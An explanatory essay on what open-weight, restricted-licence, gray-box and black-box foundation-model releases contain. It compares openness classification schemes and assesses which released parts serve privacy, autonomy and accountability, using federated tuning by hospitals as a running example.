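# Open-weight, restricted-licence and gray-box foundation models: which kinds of openness matter for privacy, autonomy and accountability

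## What a model release contains and the ways to get access to one

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from very large and varied data and that people can adapt to many tasks, such as translating, writing code or summarising documents. Some developers let anyone download their models. Others keep a model on their own machines and sell access to it, and many do something in between, because developers decide separately how to release each part of a model and on what legal terms. "Open" therefore covers quite different arrangements, and a user who needs one kind of openness can easily end up with another.

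A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes can download one and run it on its own computers. It can also pay a company that hosts a model and lets customers tune it, and upload a few thousand notes paired with good summaries. Or it can send each note as text to a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, and get a summary back. The choice affects where the notes go and what the hospital can do with the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists medical note-taking among the tasks for which developers adapt downloadable models.

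### The parts of a release

The weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model outputs. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion of them, according to Willison's weblog note on the release, *Inkling* (2026). Weights are useless without the architecture, the design that fixes what layers of calculation the model has and how they connect. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists what each part of a model lets its holder do, and its entry for trained weights begins "Alone, nothing". An engineer who has only the architecture learns something about how to build a similar model. Anyone who has both, and suitable machines, can run the model or train it further at a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

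Running a model also takes deployment code (researchers mostly write "inference code"), the program that passes an input through the weights and returns the result. This code does nothing without weights, but it is the easiest part to replace. Seger and colleagues point out that outside developers can write their own version, or have a language model write it, and that it need not match the original. Developers often put their safety filters in this code, where they are easy to remove or leave out. For example, a user of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its filter by deleting one line. A hospital that downloads a model may therefore not get the safeguards of the developer's own product.

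*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a sensible minimum for a usable download: the complete weights, a full description of the architecture, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model processes), and enough code to run the model on any input and see the probability it assigns to every possible continuation.

Training code is the program that adjusted the model's weights. Someone who has the code but not the weights could in principle train the model again, but would also need the data and the computing power. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so nearly everyone who has the code without the weights can only study it.

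Training data are the texts, images or other material from which the model learned. Someone who has only the data can search them, for instance for patient records or exam questions on which the developer later reported a good score, but cannot use them to summarise a document. With the training code and a great deal of money, that person could train a model on the data, though Seger and colleagues note that a new training run may produce different weights that work equally well. Having the data also doesn't make it easy to remove a record from a trained model. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) see no trivial method of removing one piece of information short of retraining the model.

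Documentation usually includes a model card, a short description of a model's purpose, training data, test results and safety features. The developer chooses what to include, and readers cannot test any of it without access to the model. Documentation can also lack detail. Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than those American laboratories usually provide, and its separate document on training data had "almost nothing of interest in it".

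The licence states what the recipient may do with the parts of a release, but doesn't by itself provide access to them. Basdevant and colleagues treat licences and documentation as attributes of the other parts. This is more useful than speaking of "the" licence of a model, because a developer can put the code under an open-source licence and the weights under a restrictive one. The formal schemes for classifying releases build on similar divisions between parts.

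### Training and tuning

Initial training, or pre-training, gives a model its general abilities. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its predictions. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Post-training is any further training or tuning after that. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a helpful assistant, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Users can also do their own post-training, as the hospital could with its pairs of notes and summaries.

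Full fine-tuning is post-training that can change every weight in the model. It requires the weights themselves and considerably more memory than running the model does.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that someone trains while the original model stays fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, one layer of a model might contain a grid of numbers, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller grids, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and the layer then uses W + BA instead of W. B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W, so the hospital could keep its adapter as a small file beside the original model.

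Prompt tuning changes the text or vectors placed before the user's input to improve the results, without changing the model's weights. "Soft" prompt tuning trains a short series of numerical vectors, so the model's interface has to accept vectors as input. In textual prompt tuning, a person or a program searches for better wording, which works on any model that accepts text.

### Four types of access

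In *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open Models*, Agrawal and Mayer (2025) sort models into four types by what users can access and which of these tuning methods they can apply. The paper is about federated learning, in which participants train a model jointly by sharing only model updates, not their data. With small changes to some of the labels, the four types are just as useful to a hospital acting alone.

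Agrawal and Mayer define an open-source model as one that comes with weights, source code, a documented architecture and training data, under a licence that permits any use, change and redistribution. "Fully open model" is a safer name because, as Seger and colleagues observe, some developers write "open source" when they mean only that people can download the model. One of Agrawal and Mayer's examples, GPT-J, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, meets their definition. The other, Mistral-7B, does not, because its developer, Mistral AI, did not release the training data. Agrawal and Mayer justify including it by its licence, Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict use.

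Agrawal and Mayer's second type, the open-weight model, comes with weights and architecture but no source code or training data. "Source code" can only mean training code here, because users need code to run the model. Their example, Meta's Llama releases, does include deployment code, as Bengio and colleagues note. Agrawal and Mayer also give this type a restrictive licence, which leaves some models unclassified. Inkling has downloadable weights, an Apache 2.0 licence and almost no information about its training data, so it fits neither their first type nor their second. It is simpler to call every model with downloadable weights an open-weight model, whatever its licence, and to add "restricted-licence" where the licence limits who may use the model or for what.

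Users reach a gray-box model only through a provider's API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider allows some tuning, typically of an adapter or a soft prompt, but keeps the original weights. On Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, customers can tune models of 1 billion to more than 1 trillion weights with LoRA, but not with full fine-tuning, and can download the weights they have trained. Thinking Machines recommends LoRA especially for reinforcement learning, so Agrawal and Mayer's table is out of date in listing RLHF as unavailable on gray-box models.

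A user of a black-box model can only send it inputs and receive its outputs. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), an experiment in which language models wrote the numbers inside a tractor's steering controller, used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in this way, through their vendors' APIs. Such a user can adapt the model only by tuning the text of the prompt. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) explains that even LoRA is unavailable, because training an adapter means tracing errors back through the model's internal calculations.

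Whether a closed model counts as gray-box or black-box depends on what its provider offers. Agrawal and Mayer list GPT-5 as a black-box model, while Bengio and colleagues use it as their example of a model that customers can fine-tune through an API. A buyer therefore has to check what access the provider currently offers.

### What "gray-box" means, and what it does not

Agrawal and Mayer use "gray-box" inconsistently. In the body of the paper it means hosted access with limited tuning, and they note that the hosted model is typically an open-weight one, which the customer could have downloaded. In the conclusion it means models with "open weights but restricted licenses". A hospital that confused the two could make a serious mistake. It can keep its notes in the building if it downloads Llama 3 under Meta's restrictive licence, but it has to hand them over if it tunes a model on someone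 else's service, whatever the licence.

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses "gray box" in yet another way, for a hosted model that returns each output with its probability. This still fits the hosted sense, since the probabilities allow limited inspection. The term is best kept for models that users can reach only through a service, and can tune or inspect to some extent without having the weights.

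People confuse how a user reaches a model with what the user is permitted to do with it. These are separate, and any form of access can come with any set of permissions.

| | Open-source licence on the weights | Restrictive terms |
|---|---|---|
| **The user downloads the weights** | Inkling, downloaded and run on the user's own machines | Llama 3, whose licence requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta first |
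| **The user works through a host's service** | Inkling, tuned on Tinker | Claude Fable 5.1, through Anthropic's API |

Inkling appears twice because Thinking Machines put the full weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and offered the same model for tuning on Tinker, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. A Tinker customer depends on the host (the company whose machines run the model, which may or may not be its developer) and has to accept the host's terms of service. But unlike Claude's customers, a Tinker customer can leave, download the same model and continue elsewhere.

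### Privacy, autonomy, control and accountability

Basdevant and colleagues list fifteen reasons people want openness, from reproducible research to cheaper public procurement. Four goals cover most of what matters to someone choosing a model.

Privacy means keeping prompts, documents and tuning data from parties who should not see them. It fails when the hospital uploads discharge letters to a tuning service and an employee of the host reads them. Ordinary conversations with a hosted model can also leave data with the vendor. In the tractor experiment, the vendor's server kept the state of each GPT-6 Astra conversation between turns. People whose details appear in a model's original training data have a separate privacy interest, which the hospital does not protect by running the model on its own premises.

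Autonomy is the freedom to run, change, share and keep using a model without another party's permission. A clinic loses this freedom when trade sanctions change and the provider's terms of use no longer allow customers in the clinic's country. Agrawal and Mayer mention such restrictions among the drawbacks of black-box services.

Control is the practical ability to change and operate a model. Autonomy gives a user permission to do this, but not the means. Basdevant and colleagues warn that adapting a large model to a specialised field is hard without substantial spending on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Inkling's licence, for example, lets the hospital do nearly anything with the model, but at two bytes per weight the file is almost two terabytes, and a hospital with one ordinary server cannot run it at a useful speed.

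Accountability is the ability of users and outsiders to check how a model was made and how it behaves, and to establish who answers for it. Checking depends partly on access. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context sways models' decisions, gives the software versions, number format and chips for the models its researchers ran themselves, but identifies GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 by a dated version name and a provider. Establishing who answers for a model is harder. Bengio and colleagues call it unclear who should be held to account when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Well-intentioned modifications can also cause problems. Suppose a software firm tunes a downloaded model and sells it to a hospital as a hosted service without naming the original. If the model's summaries start to leave out drug allergies, the hospital cannot run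 the same notes through the original to check whether the tuning caused the fault, and it does not know which developer to ask.

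## Working out what a developer has released

Developers spread the parts of a model over several websites, so finding out what they have released takes some searching. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) checked the web page and licence of each of ten leading models, along with the developer's Hugging Face and GitHub accounts. It makes sense to start with the files, which are the best evidence, then read the licence, the technical report and any training-data documentation, and finally note what is missing.

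### Making the list

The repository, the online folder that holds a release, shows whether people can get the weights. The only way to be sure is to download and run them, because developers sometimes announce weights before they publish them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category in its ranking for such models, "Weights promised, not shipped". File size also helps identify what has been released. A folder of a few hundred megabytes under the name of a very large model probably holds only an adapter, which cannot be used without the original weights.

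Code takes closer reading, because a developer may publish only some of it. Meta released scripts for fine-tuning Llama, and DeepSeek released code for reinforcement learning and for distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. IBM described its training methods in detail but did not release the code. RedMonk, a firm of software-industry analysts, credits none of the three companies with releasing its training code in its post *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026). That is right for a yes-or-no entry, where "yes" should mean that the code covers the whole process from raw data to finished weights, including the settings. But "partly released" would be a more useful entry for DeepSeek's R1 model than the "Private" that Nobel and colleagues give it, because a team planning its own reinforcement learning could use the released code.

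The licence file comes next. On Hugging Face the uploader picks the licence tag that visitors see, so the text of the file is better evidence, and the reader should check that it covers the weights as well as the code. Often there is nothing to read. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, put the share of Hugging Face models without a licence at about 65%, and the share of datasets at 72%. In a later sample, which the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* describes, about half of the models had none. (The Open Source Initiative is the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software and a list of approved licences.)

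Checking a tuned model's licence also means checking the licence of the model it was tuned from. White and colleagues describe developers releasing tuned versions of restricted-licence models under Apache 2.0 without the right to do so, and warn that people who use these versions can face legal consequences.

The technical report is the developer's own account of how it built and tested the model, and even a long one can leave questions open. It can describe the architecture, which readers should be able to confirm in the deployment code, and it gives test scores. Outsiders can reproduce those scores only if the developer also publishes the test code and any test questions it wrote itself.

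A developer may document its training data with a download, a full list of sources, or a paragraph about "publicly available" text. Only the download counts as released data. A full list is useful if it explains where to find each source and how the developer filtered it, although links break and public data can disappear. The paragraph is of very little use. Even a download may be incomplete, because it may omit the data for fine-tuning and for training on human feedback, which are also training data. Nobel and colleagues also point out that developers often filter their data with other models that outsiders cannot inspect.

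Nobel and colleagues record a part as private when they have searched the usual places and found nothing. This is reasonable, but an unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than a refusal. The list should therefore separate "not found" from "withheld", and give the date and the places searched for each part not found. The training data of Mistral-7B belong under "withheld" because Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in a Hugging Face discussion in October 2023 that the company could not share details of the training or the datasets "due to the highly competitive nature of the field".

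### Four schemes for sorting releases

After making the list, a user can apply one of several published schemes. Three of them classify the release: the Model Openness Framework of White and colleagues, the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition 1.0, and a typology that the G7 digital ministers approved on 29 May 2026.

| Scheme and level | What the developer must release, apart from training data | Training data |
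|---|---|---|
| **Framework, Class III (Open Model)** | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card | A data card (a summary of the data) |
| **Framework, Class II (Open Tooling)** | All of Class III, plus training code, deployment code, test code, test data and supporting tools | A data card |
| **Framework, Class I (Open Science)** | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the code that prepared the data, and weights saved during training | The datasets, under any licence or none |
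| **Open Source AI Definition 1.0** | Weights, architecture, and all code for preparing data, training and running | Detailed information may replace the data |
| **G7: Open Source AI with Open Data** | Weights, deployment code, training code | All of it, under an open-source licence |
| **G7: Open Source AI** | Weights, deployment code, training code | All of it, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible |
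| **G7: Open Weights AI** | Weights and deployment code, under an open-source licence | Nothing |
| **G7: Weights Available AI** | Weights and deployment code, under a licence with restrictions | Nothing |

The G7's "Open Weights AI" leaves out open-weight models whose licence limits their use. Those are Weights Available AI.

White and colleagues distinguish completeness from openness, which people often confuse. Completeness is how many of 17 components the developer has released (two of them, sample outputs and metadata, are optional). Openness is whether each component has a suitable open licence. Their online tool lists each component as validly licensed, invalidly licensed or unreleased, and a model gets the highest class for which every required component passes. A restrictive licence on one required component is enough to exclude a model from every class. BLOOM, a language model from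 the BigScience research project, fails because its licence restricts some uses, however much else the project published.

Developers classify their own models under this framework, so a badge is only the developer's claim, though other people can file a dispute. The accompanying machine-readable file lists a model's components but omits any under a restrictive or custom licence. Someone who relied on it could conclude that a model's weights were unavailable when anyone could download them.

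The Open Source AI Definition classifies a system as either open source or not. The Open Source Initiative approved the definition in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer may supply "data information" instead of the training data, as long as a skilled person could use it to build "a substantially equivalent system". Data information must include a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share, with its origin, selection, labelling and filtering. It must also list the public data and the data available from third parties, sometimes for a fee, and explain how to get both.

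The definition does not fit neatly between the framework's classes. In the Open Source Initiative's checklist, which borrows the framework's components, the model card, test code and test results are optional. A release could therefore meet the definition but not qualify even for Class III because it lacks a model card. A Class II release could fail the definition because the developer withheld the data-cleaning code.

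Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. These results do not certify the models, and the organisation does not intend to review individual models, so a buyer has to assess a model or find someone else to do it.

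The G7 (2026) typology is simpler and has no legal force. It covers the weights, the two kinds of code, the training data and any restrictions on use, and no tier requires a model card or a technical report. Its exception for training data is narrow. A developer that cannot legally share medical records may describe them instead and still call its model Open Source AI, but a developer that withholds its data for commercial reasons may not. RedMonk's summary, that the tier "may or may not include training data", omits this condition. The ministers did not name anyone to decide when sharing is impossible, so the developer's lawyers decide first.

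It is unclear whether the Open Source AI Definition has an equally narrow exception. Its text requires a list of public data and directions for finding them, but does not plainly oblige a developer to publish everything it could. In its answers to questions, the Open Source Initiative is stricter, stating that data anyone may copy and pass on "must be shared". Its *OSI town hall presentation* likewise describes a duty to share whatever the developer legally and technically can. Yet the Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the G7 text, said that text differs from its own definition by limiting the exception to legal or technical impossibility. Anyone who reports that a model meets the definition based on data information alone should state which reading they used.

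Nobel and colleagues offer a breakdown into eight parts, without grades: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational control and records, the application layer, and the human layer. Compute is the hardware and electricity needed to train and run a model. A system prompt is text that whoever runs the model puts before the user's input to steer the answers. Operational controls include safety filters, and the records include usage logs and audit trails.

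These extra parts matter most to customers of a hosted service. A hospital that runs a downloaded model writes its own system prompt and keeps its own logs. If it uses a hosted service instead, a change to a hidden prompt could alter the summaries of its notes even if the weights stayed the same, and the hospital would have no record of the change unless the host provided one. Nobel and colleagues found no continuing audit logs or performance figures for any of the ten models they examined, including the six with downloadable weights.

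### How many models qualify

In 2026, RedMonk applied the G7 tiers to 68 models. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as Open Weights AI and 20 as Weights Available AI. None qualified for either open-source tier.

RedMonk's count of zero depends on how it chose its sample. It left out OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and EleutherAI's Pythia, both of which come with data, code and weights, because it considered them not particularly competitive with the models it tracks. The count is good evidence that a buyer who wanted one of the stronger models in 2026 could not get one that was open source in the G7's sense, but it does not rule out less competitive models that meet that definition.

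Mozilla's later count, in its September 2026 edition, similarly finds that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the "data recipe" the Open Source Initiative requires. Mozilla's selection has a similar limit, since the introduction to the same edition praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model. The later licence figures also resemble RedMonk's even split. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first edition had an approved open-source licence, but adds that this does not make them open-source AI.

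### Five models, three schemes

The table below applies the three schemes to a fully open model, three open-weight models and a model that customers can tune only through the developer's service.

| Model | Model Openness Framework | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | G7 typology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo** (Ai2) | Class I, if every part has an accepted licence | Met | Open Source AI with Open Data, if the data have an open-source licence |
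| **DeepSeek R1** (MIT licence) | Class III at most | Not met | Open Weights AI |
| **Kimi K3** (Moonshot AI) | Class III at most, and no class if the licence restricts use | Very probably not met | Open Weights AI or Weights Available AI, depending on the licence |
| **Mistral-7B** (Apache 2.0) | No class, for lack of a data card | Not met | Open Weights AI |
| **GPT-5**, tuned through OpenAI's service | No class | Not met | No tier |

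The entry for Olmo relies partly on the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), which describes the model as open-source AI with its full training dataset and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). A buyer should still check the particular version. The schemes can disagree about such a model even when everything is published, because the framework accepts datasets under any licence and the G7's top tier does not. Web text often belongs to many owners, and a developer may have no right to put an open-source licence on it. A fully published model trained on such text could therefore reach the framework's Class I but miss the G7's top tier.

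DeepSeek released R1's weights and deployment code under the MIT licence, an open-source licence with very few conditions. R1 cannot reach Class II because DeepSeek has not released the full training code, and it reaches Class III only if a reviewer agrees that its published documents cover everything a data card would.

In July 2026 OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, called Kimi K3 an open-weight model. That means people can download the weights, but the label fits two of the G7's tiers, and only the licence determines which one applies. The table says "very probably" because Mozilla found no data recipe in any of the sixteen notable releases it examined.

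The schemes differ most in how they classify Mistral-7B. It ranks respectably in the G7 typology, which at that level requires only the weights, the deployment code and an open-source licence. It does not qualify under the framework, because Mistral refused to describe the training data. Agrawal and Mayer label it open source on the basis of the licence alone. The G7 typology is more useful to a company that wants to tune the model and sell the result, while the framework is more useful to someone who needs to know what the model was trained on.

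None of the three schemes separates gray-box from black-box access. GPT-5 falls outside all of them, as would a model that customers could not tune at all. Hosting also does not change the class of a model whose weights are public, so Inkling is still Open Weights AI when a customer tunes it on Tinker. A buyer who uses a hosted model therefore has to look up the model and the service separately.

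### Wrong labels

Agrawal and Mayer's mistake is common, and an Apache licence makes it easy to make. The licence is open source, so people call the whole model open source, including the parts they have never seen. White and colleagues attribute some mislabelling to this kind of confusion, since open-source licences were written for ordinary software. They also use a harsher word, "openwashing", for companies that advertise a model as open while releasing little or restricting its use.

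The standard example is Llama, which Meta promoted as open source while withholding the training code and data. Nobel and colleagues note that its terms also rule out some uses. Even OpenUK, which was Meta's partner at the launch of Llama 2 in 2023, describes that model as "never open source but open innovation".

Governments have added to the confusion. Nobel and colleagues criticise the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for more or less equating "open source" with "open weight", and find a similar simplification in the European Union's AI Act. Their appendix contains a smaller mistake in the other direction, listing the Open Source AI Definition as requiring training data under a permissive licence when the definition accepts information about the data instead.

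The G7 ministers recommend that anyone who describes a model as "open" should name the parts that are available and any restrictions on them. A description such as "weights and deployment code under Apache 2.0, training data withheld" is longer than "open source", but readers can check it, and it stays true whichever definition prevails.

### Does open source require the training data?

People disagree about whether a model should still be called "open source" when its developer has not published the training data. Hardly anyone in this argument objects to publishing the data.

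The case for requiring training data starts from a comparison with software. Anyone with a program's source code can rebuild the program and see what went into it, but nobody outside the developer can repeat a model's training without the data. RedMonk accepts this as a legitimate objection to any definition that lets developers leave data out. Before the final version of the Open Source Initiative's definition appeared, a contributor to its forum argued in *[bug] OSAID RC1 still mentions the freedom to study* that the definition promises the freedom to study a system but allows data that nobody can share, and so cannot be studied. The developers with the most to hide also have the strongest motive to declare their data unshareable. A description of the data is a poor substitute because it comes from the developer, and readers cannot tell whether a source has been left out, by accident or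 on purpose.

The Open Source Initiative's best argument against requiring developers to release training data comes from fields such as medicine, where a hospital may be allowed to train a model on its patients' records but forbidden to publish them. Under such a requirement, the model could not qualify as open source even if the hospital released everything else. Copyright creates a similar problem, because the law may permit training on a text but not redistributing it, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. Some Indigenous communities also have their own rules about who may share their knowledge. Requiring the data would limit open-source AI to models built from freely shareable data, while closed developers could continue to use other data as well.

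The organisation also denies that training data are equivalent to source code. People who want to change a trained model usually start from its weights, and the volunteers who helped write the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important for this than the data. With a good description of the data, a second hospital could arrange its own records in the same structure and train its own version, or a developer could remove the private records and retrain on the remaining public data.

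Each side is right about a different freedom. The weights, the code and a careful description of the training data give developers much of what they need to modify a model, and a team can fine-tune Mistral-7B without even the description. But these are not enough for studying a model. To show the advantage of open source over open weights, the Open Source Initiative cites an experiment in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it. The experiment relied on the full training dataset, which the Initiative's own definition of open-source AI does not always require developers to release.

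The G7's separate tier for models with fully published data is better than using one name for both freedoms, which was bound to disappoint someone. The medical model can still be called open source, and researchers can see which models come with data they can search. The remaining weakness is that developers have a say in what data counts as impossible to share.

The two sides also agree on a good deal. *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), from the European think tank Open Future, says the definition is valuable mainly because it takes a clear position on what is not open-source AI. Llama and Mistral-7B both fail under either side's rule. However, the definition has had little success as a label for models that people choose. OpenUK concludes that it "did not gain support" and prefers schemes that assess a model part by part. In November 2026, two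 years after publishing the definition, the Open Source Initiative reported on the first of a series of meetings to discuss its future.

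## Which released parts serve which goal

Whether a missing part matters depends on what the user wants from the model. A hospital that wants to keep its patient notes private may not care that the developer has withheld the training data, but a regulator investigating biased summaries may care about that most. Agrawal and Mayer work out which parts serve which goals for people who tune models by federated learning. They argue that researchers in that field should build on open models, because a black-box model defeats the purpose of the method. They rank open weights and code as most important, followed by an unrestrictive licence and then open training data.

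### How federated learning works

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed federated learning for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). A phone keyboard predicts words better if its model has learned from what people type, but their typing includes passwords and private messages. Federated learning sends the model to the phones and collects only the changes each phone makes to it.

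Suppose three hospitals want to tune a summarising model together. A coordinating server sends each hospital the same weights. Each hospital trains its copy on its own notes, then returns the new weights to the server but keeps the notes. The server averages the three sets of weights and sends out the result for the next round.

A hospital with more notes counts for more in the average. If the hospitals have n₁, n₂ and n₃ notes, for a total of n, and their training produces the values w₁, w₂ and w₃ for a given weight, that weight's new value is (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / n. The table shows this for one weight that started the round at 0.40 in all three hospitals.

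| Hospital | Notes | Share of all notes | Weight after local training | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| **B** | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| **C** | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 1.0 | | **0.60** |

All three hospitals start the next round with 0.60. A plain average would have given 0.67, because hospital A would have had as much influence as hospital C despite having a sixth of the notes. The server repeats the calculation for every weight the hospitals are training.

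Participants who train a model separately and then average their weights have to start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues showed this with two small models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full set of training images than either model alone. Hospitals that want to tune a model together in this way therefore each need a copy of its weights, which the provider of a closed model will not supply.

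With a large model, participants usually train and exchange adapters, because sending all the weights in every round would take too long. Averaging LoRA adapters introduces a small error, because the model uses the product of two grids of numbers, B and A, but the server averages each grid separately. If each grid were a single number, and one hospital had B = 1 and A = 3 while another had B = 3 and A = 1, both products would be 3. The averaged B and A would each be 2, and their product would be 4. *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called FLoRA, which avoids this error by stacking the adapters.

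### Why federated learning is a good test

Federated learning takes a lot of work, because the hospitals need their own machines, have to agree on software and must keep exchanging files. If they were willing to give their notes to an outside company, that company could tune the model on all the notes at once. The hospitals do the extra work to keep their data and control the training, so they lose that benefit if an unreleased part forces them to give up either.

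Agrawal and Mayer judge the parts of a model against three goals. Privacy means participants keep their training data to themselves. Autonomy means they decide which data to use and how to contribute. Heterogeneity means participants can have different kinds of data, so the model learns from a wide range of cases. Agrawal and Mayer mainly consider organisations with powerful machines, such as hospitals, rather than people with phones.

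Keeping data local doesn't guarantee privacy. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that participants still have to trust the server to some extent, and that the updates they send can reveal private data. With a simple model that only registers which words appear in a text, an update can reveal exactly which words someone typed. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) argues that federated learning cannot safeguard private data in language-model training.

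Some researchers combine federated learning with black-box models anyway. In Fed-BBPT, each participant trains a small model that generates prompts. The participant sends a prompt and its own data to the black-box model, scores the answer, and adjusts the small model using only the scores, because the provider's API does not return the calculations that would show which way to adjust it. The server averages the small models as usual. Hospitals using this method would hide their notes from one another and from the server, but they would all send those notes to the same provider.

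Guo and colleagues nevertheless say that federated prompt tuning through an API protects privacy best among the approaches they survey. That may be right about what participants reveal to one another, since a shared prompt contains much less than a full set of weights. But it is wrong about what they reveal to a provider that receives the notes as readable text, and on this point Agrawal and Mayer have the better argument.

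### Agrawal and Mayer's verdicts

For each part of a model, Agrawal and Mayer assess whether withholding or restricting it would harm each goal severely, in a limited or indirect way, or not at all.

Closed weights and code severely reduce both privacy and autonomy. Participants can use the model only through its provider's API, so they have to send their data to the provider. They also need permission to tune the model, and the provider's safety policies may rule out what they want to do. Diversity suffers only slightly, because a hosted model can still learn from any kind of data. However, the provider may exclude some participants, whose data would then be missing. The code belongs with the weights because, without it and a description of the architecture, the weights would be hard or impossible to use and participants would again depend on the provider.

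A restrictive licence has no effect on privacy, since the hospitals can still download the model and keep their notes to themselves. It severely affects autonomy, because they cannot freely decide what to do with the tuned model. It again has only a slight effect on diversity, because a participant may be unable to afford the licence or, in a country under sanctions, to get one. Agrawal and Mayer conclude that participants can use a restricted-licence model for private tuning if they study the licence first. The paper's title originally recommended "open-source models" and now recommends "open models".

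Keeping the training data closed affects none of the three goals. Participants can tune a model on their own data without knowing what it was first trained on. A hospital whose notes are in Basque would do badly with a model trained almost entirely on English, but it can find this out by trying the model, and publishing the English data would not help.

### Corrections to the verdicts

Released weights protect privacy only if users run them on machines they control. A hospital that tunes Inkling on Tinker, for example, still sends its notes to an outside service.

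Users can also keep data on their own machines without released weights. Guo and colleagues mention black-box models that run on the participant's machines but hide their internals. They also describe off-site tuning, in which a model's owner splits it into a small adapter and a large fixed remainder, then compresses the remainder by leaving out layers. The user receives both pieces, tunes the adapter locally against the compressed copy, and returns only the adapter. Agrawal and Mayer call open models "necessary, but not sufficient" for privacy in federated learning. These two alternatives make "necessary" a little too strong, but both need the owner's cooperation, and off-site tuning protects only the tuning data. The finished model stays with the owner, so the hospital would still have to send the owner each new note to be summarised.

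The verdict on code covers architecture, deployment code and training code together, though developers release them separately. In the paper's first version, Agrawal, Mertel and Mayer (2025) gave the architecture and code their own row, but with the same marks as the weights. That is fair for the architecture, because the weights can't be used without it. It is too harsh for deployment code, which outsiders can rewrite if they know the architecture, and wrong for training code. Nobel and colleagues found released training code for only one of the six downloadable models they examined, Nvidia's Nemotron 4. Hospitals with large enough machines could still run and tune any of the six without sending clinical notes to anyone.

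Restrictive licences severely limit autonomy, but not every open-weight model has one. Agrawal and Mayer's table of model types describes open-weight models as restrictively licensed, yet four of the six, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, have permissive licences on their weights. Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 3 do not, though their deployment code is permissively licensed.

How much a restrictive licence limits autonomy also depends on its terms and on the user's plans. A rule about companies with 700 million monthly users would not affect three hospitals, but a ban on sharing modified versions could matter greatly to them, because the server sends a modified model or adapter to three separate organisations in every round. "Severe" is therefore best read as describing how bad the effect can be. Calling the effect severe also depends on a broader idea of autonomy than Agrawal and Mayer's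 definition, which covers only the choice of data and the way of contributing. Their argument about licences concerns what participants may do with the model afterwards, and the broader meaning is more useful.

### What changes when accountability counts

The verdict on training data holds only if nobody needs to know why the model behaves as it does. Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators would need to search the training data for night scenes, people with different skin tones and people with disabilities to tell whether the model could have learned to recognise someone like her. With the weights, they could test whether the model gives less priority to some pedestrians or does worse in poor light. The car's logs might show whether it failed to detect her, took her for a shadow or braked too late.

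Post-training data also matter here. Basdevant and colleagues point out that preference datasets, which record the answers people preferred among several options, help outsiders understand how a developer taught a model what to say and what to refuse. A hospital might want to see such data if a model kept softening bad news in its summaries.

Agrawal and Mayer discuss transparency, though not as one of the goals in their table. They note that users of a hosted model cannot be sure which system prompt is in use, and that promising methods for explaining a model's output need its weights. In federated learning, the participants also cannot inspect one another's data. The paper's first version calls combining federated learning with a black-box model a "double black-box problem". An open model solves only half of this problem. If the three hospitals tune Olmo and the summaries get worse, hospital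 A can search Olmo's original training data but not hospital B's notes.

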